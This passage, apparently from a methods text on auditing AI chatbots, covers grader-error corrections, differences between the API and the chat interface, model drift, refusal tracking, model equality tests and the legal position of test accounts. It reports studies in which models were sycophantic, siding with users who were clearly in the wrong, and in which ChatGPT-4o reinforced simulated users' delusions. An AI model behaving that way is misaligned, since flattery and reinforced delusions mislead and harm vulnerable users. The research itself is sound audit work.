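An answer without a direct link counted as having a significant sourcing issue, and so counted toward the 45 percent, even if every statement in it was true. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), therefore overstates the result when it describes the 45 percent as how often assistants misrepresent news. The rule about links matters most for Gemini, which gave no direct links in 42 percent of its answers. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of answers, so Gemini's poor overall result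 comes mainly from sourcing.

The prompts probably contributed to Gemini's sourcing errors. Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster while linking to another outlet or to nothing. The BBC/EBU report suggests that the instruction may have caused this, and few ordinary users would add one. The broadcasters had also removed their technical blocks on AI systems for the test, which gave the assistants better access to news than they normally have.

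The report gives no coefficient of agreement between journalists. It describes shared briefings, definitions and examples, but the rate of significant issues ranged from 26 to 67 percent across the 23 sets. Each set had about 118 answers, so chance alone would put most sets' rates within about 9 points of the average. The rest of the spread could come from how well the assistants handle each language, which sources were available, or how strict the journalists were. If every broadcaster had also rated the same translated answers, the study could have separated the journalists' strictness from the quality of the answers.

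After the ratings, project teams checked whether the evidence supported each significant issue. This removes false alarms, but the report describes no equivalent check of answers rated as having no issues, except for their sourcing. Errors the raters missed would therefore have stayed in the data.

The results also depended heavily on which questions were asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The study is strong evidence that serious errors were common across assistants and languages in mid-2025. But because it used only 30 questions, its estimate of the rate for news questions in general is much less certain.

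### Correcting for grader error

A grader's mistakes do not simply cancel out. Suppose that 10 percent of a chatbot's answers contain dangerous advice. The grader catches 90 percent of these and correctly clears 95 percent of the others. If r is the true rate, s the share of true cases caught and c the share of other answers cleared, then

observed rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

This gives 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135. The auditor would report 13.5 percent, because the false alarms among the many harmless answers outnumber the missed cases. Solving for r gives the correction:

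r = (observed rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

Here that is (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.10, the true rate.

If the grader has the same error rates in both conditions, the gap between them will look smaller than it is. For example, true rates of 10 and 20 percent could appear as 13.5 and 22 percent, a gap of 8.5 points instead of 10. If the grader's accuracy differs between conditions, it can create a gap where none exists.

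For example, an auditor compares answers to questions in standard English with answers to questions in a dialect. The true rate of dangerous advice is 10 percent in both. The grader reads each question along with its answer. Because it misreads some of the dialect, it correctly labels only 85 percent of the harmless answers to the dialect questions as harmless.

| | Standard English | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
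| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Harmless answers the grader clears | 95% | 85% |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| Corrected with each condition's own error rates | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 4.4% | 15.6% |

Using the average error rates widens the false gap from 9 points to about 11, so the auditor has to estimate the grader's errors separately for each condition.

Such differences are realistic. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine automated systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs, which members of the affected communities had labeled as derogatory or reclaimed. All the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions, so clearer instructions may not fix a biased grader. The posts were short and covered only three slurs,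 so the problem could be much larger or smaller for chatbot answers.

Estimating the error rates requires answers that careful human graders have labeled. A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about ten dangerous ones. If the grader caught nine of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55 to almost 100 percent. It is more efficient to have people check one random sample of the answers the grader flagged and another of those it cleared:

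r = observed rate × share of flagged answers confirmed + (1 − observed rate) × share of cleared answers found dangerous

In the first example, people would confirm two-thirds of the flagged answers and find about 1.2 percent of the cleared ones dangerous, which again gives 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. These shares depend on the true rate, so auditors also need to estimate them separately for each condition, even if the grader is equally good in all of them. At a true rate of 20 percent, for example, people would confirm 82 percent of the flagged answers.

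For rare failures, people should read every flagged answer. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the same grader flags 5.9 percent of answers, and about 85 percent of those flags are false alarms. Missed failures also raise the number of clean runs an auditor needs. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate takes 299 clean runs if the grader catches every failure and 332 if it catches 90 percent of them.

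### How the choice of grader changes conclusions

An auditor who uses a model as a grader must choose the model, write its instructions and decide how to turn its output into categories. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models do 37 labeling tasks from published social science research, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

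They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK took more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test on human labels and on a model's labels. An audit that compares two conditions has the same structure.

GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26.3 percent of the time. When the human labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 31.7 percent of the time and showed one in the opposite direction 4.3 percent of the time. Weighting the two kinds of hypothesis equally gives an overall error rate of (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2, or about 31 percent. For the smallest models, it was about 50 percent.

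Some of these errors reflect how the study defines a wrong conclusion. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049, a second set of equally good human labels could easily give 0.06, and the study would count the second result as an error. Errors were most common near the 5 percent threshold, but they also occurred for clear effects, and the estimates changed little when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human results.

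Current graders probably do better, because the models tested are now old and the researchers limited each reply to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. But high accuracy did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. This can happen when most of the errors fall in one group, as in the dialect example.

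High agreement between human coders did not predict reliable results from models. Hu and colleagues' alpha of 0.98 for relevance is therefore a good reason to trust their coders, but not to replace them with a model that hasn't been checked on the same task.

The freedom to choose the grader's model and prompt also makes it easy to get a desired result. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7 percent. An auditor should therefore fix the grader's model, version and prompt in the plan, along with a few alternatives, and report the results from all of them.

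Human labels gave the best protection against false findings. With 100 human labels and no model, Baumann and colleagues found a false difference about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 to 40 percent when they added uncorrected model labels. Statistical methods that use the human labels to correct the model's errors reduced false findings to similar levels but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. An auditor who accuses a company of treating two groups differently may accept more missed effects, but a method that misses most real differences is of little use for showing that a chatbot treats the groups alike.

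## Interfaces, APIs and models that change without notice

An audit of "ChatGPT" may have tested either the ChatGPT website or one of OpenAI's models through the API, without the website's hidden instructions, filters and memory. Hannák and colleagues avoided search engines' APIs, but auditors of language models often use the API because, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues note in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), large experiments are easier and cheaper there.

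The date of an audit matters because companies replace and adjust their models, sometimes without telling anyone. An auditor needs to know which system produced the answers and whether it changed during the audit.

### The same questions by both routes

Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the two routes for seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini). Between March and May 2026, they sent 1,458 prompts five times by each route. Most of the prompts, 858, came from shortened versions of six standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The others tested social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

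The researchers tried to make the route the only difference. They sent all requests from one network, and each company's accounts had the same subscription and settings. They started each run in a new browser profile, with memory, chat history and web search turned off. Gemini's web search could not be turned off, so they began every Gemini prompt with an instruction not to use it. Their program typed each prompt instead of pasting it, because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

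The program waited until every browser window and API connection was ready, then sent each question by both routes within seconds. If a company had updated its model everywhere mid-experiment, both sides of the comparison would have been affected. At the researchers' limit of 150 questions every three hours, one pass through the prompts takes about 29 hours, which helps explain why auditors prefer the API.

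All seven systems were more accurate through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points. The average gap was 3.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6.

Much of that average gap comes from the sycophancy test, which does not measure accuracy in the usual sense. Each of its 100 items pairs a post by someone who asks whether they behaved badly with a rewritten version in which the poster is clearly in the wrong. A model fails if it takes the poster's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27 percent of the pairs through the API and 56 percent in the chat interface. Without this test, the average gap is about 2.4 points.

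Answers also varied more in the chat interface than through the API. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time in the chat interface and 96.9 percent of the time through the API. An auditor who uses a pilot through the API to choose the number of repeats may therefore collect too few answers from the chat interface.

The ranking of the systems also depended on whether they were tested through the API or the chat interface. On the bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API but lost to it by 3.1 points in the chat interface. Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings of the seven systems using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine tests.

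Part of this disagreement is probably due to chance. On the knowledge test MMLU, where the correlation was only 0.11, all seven systems scored between about 92 and 96 percent on 96 questions. One more correct answer could move a system up several places, so two batches of API runs would also produce somewhat different rankings. The correlation was 0.96 on the test of expert knowledge, where scores varied more widely, from about 12 to 63 percent.

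Wang and colleagues conclude that switching to the chat interface can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because GPT 5.4 with reasoning turned off scored 1.3 points lower on average than GPT 5.3, so going back a version would have slightly improved performance.

### Copying the chat interface through the API

An auditor who could make the API behave like the chat interface could easily collect realistic answers. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by adding the companies' hidden instructions to API requests. They had instructions for five of the seven systems, and used publicly circulating versions that may be incomplete or out of date.

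Adding the instructions to the API lowered the agreement between runs from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, close to the level in the chat interface, so the instructions may explain much of the extra variation there. But they did not close the accuracy gap, and sometimes widened it considerably. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88 percent through the plain API and 91 percent in the chat interface, but only 63 percent through the API with the instructions.

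The researchers report an average gap size of 6.5 points without the instructions and 6.4 with them. Averaging the 45 individual gaps they list gives 3.8 and 4.2 points instead. The instructions made no useful difference by either calculation.

Changing the temperature and other sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight experiments, where accuracy changed by 2.2 points. These experiments covered only the bias test and HellaSwag, where the gaps were fairly small. The amount of reasoning might still explain the largest gap in accuracy, which was 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

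The study's main limit is that an outsider cannot confirm that the chat interface and the API serve the same model. Companies rarely reveal which exact version answers in the chat interface, so Wang and colleagues used documentation and names to match each product to an API model. If the versions differ, some of the gap comes from the models rather than from instructions or filters. The result is still a good reason to test the chat interface directly, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists.

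Results may also differ between accounts. On the bias test, three ChatGPT accounts with the same subscription scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but they were about as large as the average gap between the routes.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

Standard tests mostly consist of single questions with known answers. Kirgis and colleagues studied longer conversations in which a chatbot might encourage a user's delusions. They used a language model, Kimi K2, to simulate a trusting user. Each conversation lasted 20 turns and opened with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, signs of mania or speculative ideas. The researchers tested every opening message on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the chat interface, which made 56 conversations. For the chat interface, research assistants copied the messages by hand.

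Two assistants graded every answer for four harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the total strength per turn, averaged over the conversations.

| | Harmful behaviors | Helpful behaviors | Suggestions of outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
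| ChatGPT-4o, chat interface | 7.40 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| ChatGPT-5, chat interface | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.85 |

For ChatGPT-4o, the gap in harmful behaviors between the API and the chat interface is 5.3, with a standard error of about 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For ChatGPT-5, the gap is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.8, so there is no evidence of a difference. An auditor who used only the API would also have overestimated the improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, because harmful behaviors fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API and 3.3 in the chat interface.

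The difference between the two routes also depended on the length of the conversation. ChatGPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated much more through the API in the early turns, but the two routes gave similar results after turn 15, so short tests would have shown a larger difference than long ones.

The two assistants often graded the same answer differently. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 over all eight behaviors, ranging from 0.09 for harmful advice to 0.68 for suggestions of outside help. Averages over 280 answers are more reliable than single grades, and the main findings held with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5 as the grader. The comparison between routes for ChatGPT-4o is therefore fairly convincing, but the figures for harmful advice are not.

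### Why auditors cannot simply correct for the route

ChatGPT-4o behaved better in the chat interface than through the API, but six of the seven systems that Wang and colleagues tested were more sycophantic in the chat interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also reports more sycophancy in the chat interface for three of four models. DeepSeek was the exception on one measure, at 82.3 percent through the API and 43.0 percent in the chat interface.

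Moderation can also differ between a model's API and its chat interface. Wang and colleagues cite *Dual Standards* (2026), in which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues compare the two. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* describes earlier evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated sensitive prompts, such as those about hate speech, more strongly in their chat interfaces. An API audit could therefore miss refusals that ordinary users get.

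The gap between API and website results can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the website. In a later round, it still scored about 75 through the API but averaged 5.5 on the website. An auditor who used November's 3-point gap to correct the later API results would have overestimated the website score by more than 60 points.

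Some comparisons between chatbot interfaces and APIs also vary other factors. For *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues had 15 people give psychological questionnaires to the chatbots they normally used, and also gave them to models through the API. Those chatbots had memory functions, so differences between their answers and the API answers could come from personalization, the interface or both.

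### Changes behind the same name

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from October 2025 with those the test's creator got in August using the same 14 opening messages. In August, ChatGPT-5 scored about ten times higher for harmful behaviors than for helpful ones, but by October that ratio had roughly reversed.

GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, and ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two dates. A change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected both models, so it is more likely that ChatGPT-5 itself changed. Each set had only 14 conversations, but a reversal this large is hard to attribute to chance.

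The model's name in the API was "gpt-5-chat-latest". OpenAI says this name points to the version currently used in ChatGPT, so it is an *alias*, a label that the company can move from one version to another. A *snapshot* is a fixed version with a date in its name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A snapshot is better for studying one unchanging model. An alias is often closer to what users currently get, but an audit that uses one can include several versions without the auditor noticing.

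### Tracking refusals on 421 social issues

To detect changes like this, an auditor has to ask the same questions repeatedly. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called AI Watchman. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 topics, including abortion, policing and censorship in China, and asked models to repeat each article word for word. Encyclopedia articles rarely contain anything that a company would want to block. They used the same saved version of each article every time, so an edit to Wikipedia could not cause a change in refusals.

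AI Watchman started a new round every two weeks, and each round took about ten days. It tracked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek through their APIs and sent DeepSeek the articles in both English and Chinese. Overall refusal rates in 2025 ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the time and GPT-5 refused 0.4 percent of the time.

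Dai and colleagues interpret GPT-5's lower overall refusal rate (1.2 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1) as support for OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the article's length as a reason, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.1 percent for GPT-5. The two models may therefore refuse because of content about equally often, although Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason.

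The program recognized refusals by phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers had collected from each model's first round. If a model started declining in different words, its measured refusal rate would fall even if it complied no more often. The program also did not count answers that left out or replaced parts of an article without notice. Auditors can avoid mistaking such changes for drift by reading, in every round, a fresh sample of the answers the program did not flag as refusals.

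Some changes concerned particular topics. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. Each topic had at most ten articles, so the rise involved only a handful of them, and AI Watchman queried the model about each article only once per round. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused and sometimes repeated 173 of the 3,121 articles. With responses to so many articles varying, a few topics could show large jumps by chance.

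The evidence about abortion is stronger because the researchers followed it up. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on the subject, and refusals by GPT-4.1 rose soon afterwards. Dai and colleagues then sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Article | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
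| Skilled worker (unrelated control) | 0 |

GPT-4.1 had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds. At a refusal rate of 75 percent, a single request has a one in four chance of not being refused. The article "Abortion" had only recently started to trigger refusals. If its refusal rate had been 88 percent all along, the chance of two earlier rounds without an explicit refusal would have been 0.12², or 1.4 percent.

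The increase was therefore probably real, as Dai and colleagues conclude, but 100 runs from before September would have settled the question. The cause is much less certain. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills that week, but this may be a coincidence.

### Twelve thousand questions during an election

A chatbot's answers about an election can change because the model changed or because the news did. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of question to tell these causes apart. *Exogenous* questions, such as who will win, have answers that events could change. *Endogenous* questions, such as how the election process works, should have stable answers. *Baseline* questions, such as mathematics problems, have nothing to do with the election.

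From July to November 2024, the researchers put over 12,000 questions to 12 models, most of them every day. The set consisted of 573 original questions, each in 22 versions, and 32 baseline questions. Eight of the models had no internet access, so their answers could reflect new events only if the company updated them. The study cost about $33,500, not counting $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

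Cen and colleagues used text embeddings to measure how far a model's answers each day were from its average answer to the same question. They looked for *step changes*, where answers shift on one day and stay different. GPT-4o's answers shifted on October 2, when OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version. No other model shifted that day, as expected if the update caused the shift.

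Another step, on September 3, is harder to explain because several Claude and GPT models shifted together. Rival companies rarely update their models on the same day, and the researchers were using dated snapshots of at least two Claude models. One possible cause is a change in the researchers' own software. They switched to a different version of Perplexity's model that day and may have changed something else too. Cen and colleagues do not identify a cause.

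Answers also fluctuated from day to day at temperature zero, even for models without internet access. Thinking Machines later described how rounding can vary with server load, which could explain this. A one-day jump is therefore weak evidence that a model was updated, and a shift that lasts for weeks is much stronger evidence.

The researchers left out chatbots because they limit the number of questions and because past chats could affect later answers. Including them would have required new accounts every day. The study therefore records changes in the models, and ChatGPT's users may have seen different changes.

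### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether an API serves the model its provider claims. Many companies offer Meta's Llama models through their own APIs. To save money, a company might use *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, or substitute a smaller model. Meta publishes the original models, so an auditor can run one independently and compare its answers with the API's.

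In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They collected about ten answers per prompt from each source and cut them off after 50 tokens. For two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both have the same token. The score is

MMD = average matches within the reference + average matches within the API − 2 × average matches between them

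Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers match at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer match at 11. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) score is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. This is the energy distance from the section on run-to-run variation, with d as the number of positions that differ. A permutation test shows whether a score of 4 is larger than chance would produce.

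With ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered versions with a median power of 77.4 percent. The alterations included quantization and *watermarking*, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test could also detect a model that had been given a little extra training, even on an unrelated subject. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from Meta's originals. At the 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce only one or two such results.

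A difference does not prove that the company deceived anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model run on different software. In the same paper, the test detected changes to smaller quantized models less than 20 percent of the time, and often only about 5 percent of the time, which is its false alarm rate when nothing has changed. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that a company has not altered the model.

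The score also depends on each token's exact position. An extra word at the beginning can shift every later token, so two answers with the same meaning may hardly match. The test can show that something changed, but the auditor still has to grade the answers to find out whether refusals or errors became more common.

Outside auditors have no original copy of GPT-6 or Claude to compare with the API's output. Gao and colleagues suggest using an earlier sample from the same API as the reference, so that the test checks for drift. Because models split text into tokens differently, an auditor who has only the text must compare characters, which makes small alterations harder to detect. In simulations, the test still detected every swap between models from different families, but its power was about 75 percent for some pairs of Llama models.

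Later methods can require more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that needs only one API answer per prompt. The test compares that answer with about 100 from a reference model, using the probabilities the reference model gives to the tokens. Outsiders can use it on open models such as Llama, but not on closed models.

### Using reference prompts to measure drift

An audit that lasts several weeks should include a set of *reference prompts* that the auditor repeats unchanged throughout. Some should concern the audit's topic and others should be unrelated to it.

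The auditor first needs to know how much answers differ between days when nothing has changed. The auditor can run the whole set of prompts on five days in the first week, and on five more days after a suspected change. There are 252 ways to divide ten days into two groups of five, so if the auditor shuffles whole days, as with whole accounts, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

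Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An auditor who tests for drift every week at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). Dai and colleagues set a good example with the abortion refusals when they treated the first signal as a reason to collect more answers and based their conclusion on those.

Prompts that a model answers differently from run to run are the most sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose an update raises the odds of a refusal by 65 percent. The refusal rate for a prompt that the model refused half the time will rise to 62 percent, but a rate of 1 percent will rise only to 1.6 percent. The test set should therefore include some prompts with refusal rates near 50 percent, as well as stable ones that reveal large changes.

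The pattern of changes can then suggest a cause:

| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers on all subjects from one system | A new model or new general instructions |
| Answers on one subject only | A new filter or rule, or news if the system searches the web |
| Answers from several companies' systems on the same day | A change in the auditor's own software |
| Answers from an open model on the auditor's computer | Almost certainly a change in the auditor's own software |

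The open model is an inexpensive control. Its weights never change, so the researchers could have used it to check whether their own setup caused the shift on September 3, 2024.

An auditor can still compare two kinds of user when the model changes during the audit if the tests alternate between them. An update then affects both, and the auditor can estimate the difference between them separately before and after the update.

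### What to record

Mosnar and colleagues could not tell whether TikTok's algorithm had changed because they did not have the original recommendations. An auditor of a chatbot can spare later researchers this problem by keeping:

- the route, website or app, subscription, account settings and network location;
- the model name shown in the interface, or the exact name in the API request and reply, and whether it is an alias or a snapshot;
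- the settings for memory, web search, other tools, reasoning, temperature and answer length;
- the full text and time of every prompt, including earlier messages in the same chat, errors and retries;
- every complete answer with its sources, preferably as a saved page or raw API response;
- the grader's version, instructions and code, along with all its grades;
- the results for the reference prompts;
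- the date and content of every change to the audit itself.

Changes to the audit itself are easy to overlook. From August 15, 2025, AI Watchman shortened and resubmitted articles that a model had refused because of their length, which could lower the refusal rate even if the model stayed the same. Cen and colleagues' limit of 128 tokens cut off many answers from models with web search before they reached the point, which made answers from different days look more alike than they were.

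Graders can also change between audits, especially if the grader is a model behind an alias. If the original answers were saved, a later researcher can grade the old and new answers together using the same version of the grader. If the difference between the two audits then disappears, it came from a change in the grading, and the chatbot may have stayed the same.

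## Legal access, detection of test accounts and what outsiders cannot see

The audits that most closely imitate ordinary use are also the most likely to break a provider's rules. They use several accounts in the chat interface, give invented names and ages, and use a program to enter the questions. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use, for example, required accurate information at sign-up and prohibited automatically extracting the chatbot's output. The API is built for automated requests, but its answers can differ from those users get in the chat interface.

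*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a company's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses of its models, from its terms of service, the contract that makes the policy enforceable. A company can respond to a violation by closing the account or suing. The paper reports that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

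Losing an account harms a chatbot audit more than a search audit. Longpre and colleagues point out that prominent models, unlike search engines, required users to have an account. ChatGPT has since opened to people without one, but an auditor still needs an account to test the effects of a declared age or stored memory.

### Fake accounts and US computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. If breaking a website's terms of service removes a user's authorization, opening a fake account is a federal crime. Sandvig and colleagues favored crowdsourced audits in 2014 partly because of this risk.

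In June 2016, Christian Sandvig, three other researchers and a nonprofit journalism group challenged the law. By 2020, only Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove's claim remained. Both had worked on the search audit by Hannák and colleagues. They planned to post fictitious jobs and job seekers on hiring websites to test whether race or gender affected a candidate's rank.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided on March 27, 2020, Judge John Bates of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. Under the ruling, a person commits the crime of unauthorized access only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password that protects someone else's information. Wilson and Mislove would log in with passwords they had created for their own test accounts, so they would not bypass such a gate.

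Bates gave several reasons for reading the law narrowly. Terms of service are long, change often and go mostly unread, so they do not give people fair warning of what is criminal. Treating violations of them as crimes would also let every website owner decide what is illegal. Finally, courts have to choose the narrower reading when a criminal statute remains ambiguous.

The ruling gives auditors limited protection. Bates dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such research, and he noted that breaking the terms of service may still have consequences under civil law. He also left open whether a researcher loses authorization once a company sends a letter ordering them to stop.

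According to the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, an account by the researchers' lawyers, the same court had decided in March 2018 that the CFAA did prohibit the fictitious accounts. The 2020 ruling reversed that reading, but it was one judge's opinion and did not bar the government from prosecuting, so the researchers appealed. They dropped the appeal after June 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had searched a government database for personal reasons.

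The ACLU of DC regards *Van Buren* as confirmation of its victory. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, also calls it a major victory for a narrow reading of the law. The Supreme Court applied a "gates-up-or-down" test, which depends on whether the user may enter the system, and the officer was allowed to enter the database. An account that anyone can open is probably safe under this test. But in a footnote, the justices declined to decide whether only technical barriers can deny access or whether limits in contracts and policies, such as terms of service, can too.

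On May 19, 2022, the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that reduces the risk further (WSGR, *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA*, 2022). Under the policy, announced in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, neither creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites nor breaking the terms of service is enough to justify charges. The examples don't include chatbots, but the general rule about terms of service should apply to them too.

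The policy also protects good-faith research into security flaws. A study of whether a chatbot gives older users worse advice may not qualify, because it isn't obviously about security. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it does not affect civil lawsuits under the CFAA or state computer-crime laws. An uninvited auditor in the United States therefore has little reason to fear federal prosecution, but a company can still close the auditor's accounts or sue, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend.

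### A right to data in the European Union

European law tolerates some audits and also gives researchers a right to certain data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has been in this group, as a "very large online search engine", since August 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so researchers cannot yet rely on them.

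Article 40 of the act provides two routes to data:

- Under Article 40(4), *vetted researchers* can request data that is not public. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. A national regulator decides whether they qualify. The research has to help detect or explain systemic risks, such as harm to elections or minors, or assess what the company does about them.
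- Under Article 40(12), researchers who have not gone through this approval, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is publicly accessible in the service's interface, again only for research on systemic risks.

Through the first route, a vetted researcher could request data that no outside test can provide, such as how often users in different age groups make each kind of request, how many answers the filters block, or which accounts took part in an experiment. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news websites. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken the service's security.

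The second route is difficult to apply to a chatbot because most ChatGPT answers, unlike Reddit posts, don't exist until someone asks for them, and only that person can see them. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the right to cover whatever is publicly accessible in ChatGPT's interface, but this may not include thousands of new answers requested by a researcher's program. A company's terms of service don't automatically override this right. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

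It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the search function from the chat function. If the chat function is not covered directly, it might still count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. An interpretation that covered only search would exclude much of what auditors study.

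Neither route replaces experiments. Records of past conversations, like user audits, provide only weak evidence about causes, so researchers still need test accounts to measure the effect of a declared age.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two commitments to independent researchers. A *legal safe harbor* is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows agreed rules on reporting flaws. A *technical safe harbor* protects the researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

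They argue that the present rules lead researchers to avoid sensitive topics or share findings only with close colleagues. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among the 23 coauthors and their colleagues, which show that the fear exists but not how many audits it has prevented.

Companies raise three main objections, and each is stronger against some audits than others.

Every chatbot answer uses computing power, and an automated account on a flat subscription may cost the provider far more than the subscription fee. But audits are small compared with ordinary traffic. If each of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU asked only one question a month, an audit of 100,000 questions would add 0.06 percent to that month's total. Providers can also control costs by limiting questions per account, without banning research.

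*Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) describes how Facebook cited European privacy law as a constraint on sharing data with researchers, and shut down accounts used by New York University's Ad Observatory. Privacy is a serious objection when researchers want real users' conversations, but it has little force against sock puppets because their histories don't belong to real people.

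A safe harbor for everyone who claims good faith would be too broad because people could abuse it. A person looking for dangerous instructions could pretend to be a researcher, and a competitor could collect answers to train its own model. This risk is a reason to attach conditions to the protection, such as limits on what researchers may publish and a duty to report serious flaws. It is a weaker reason to forbid audits of restaurant recommendations or voting advice.

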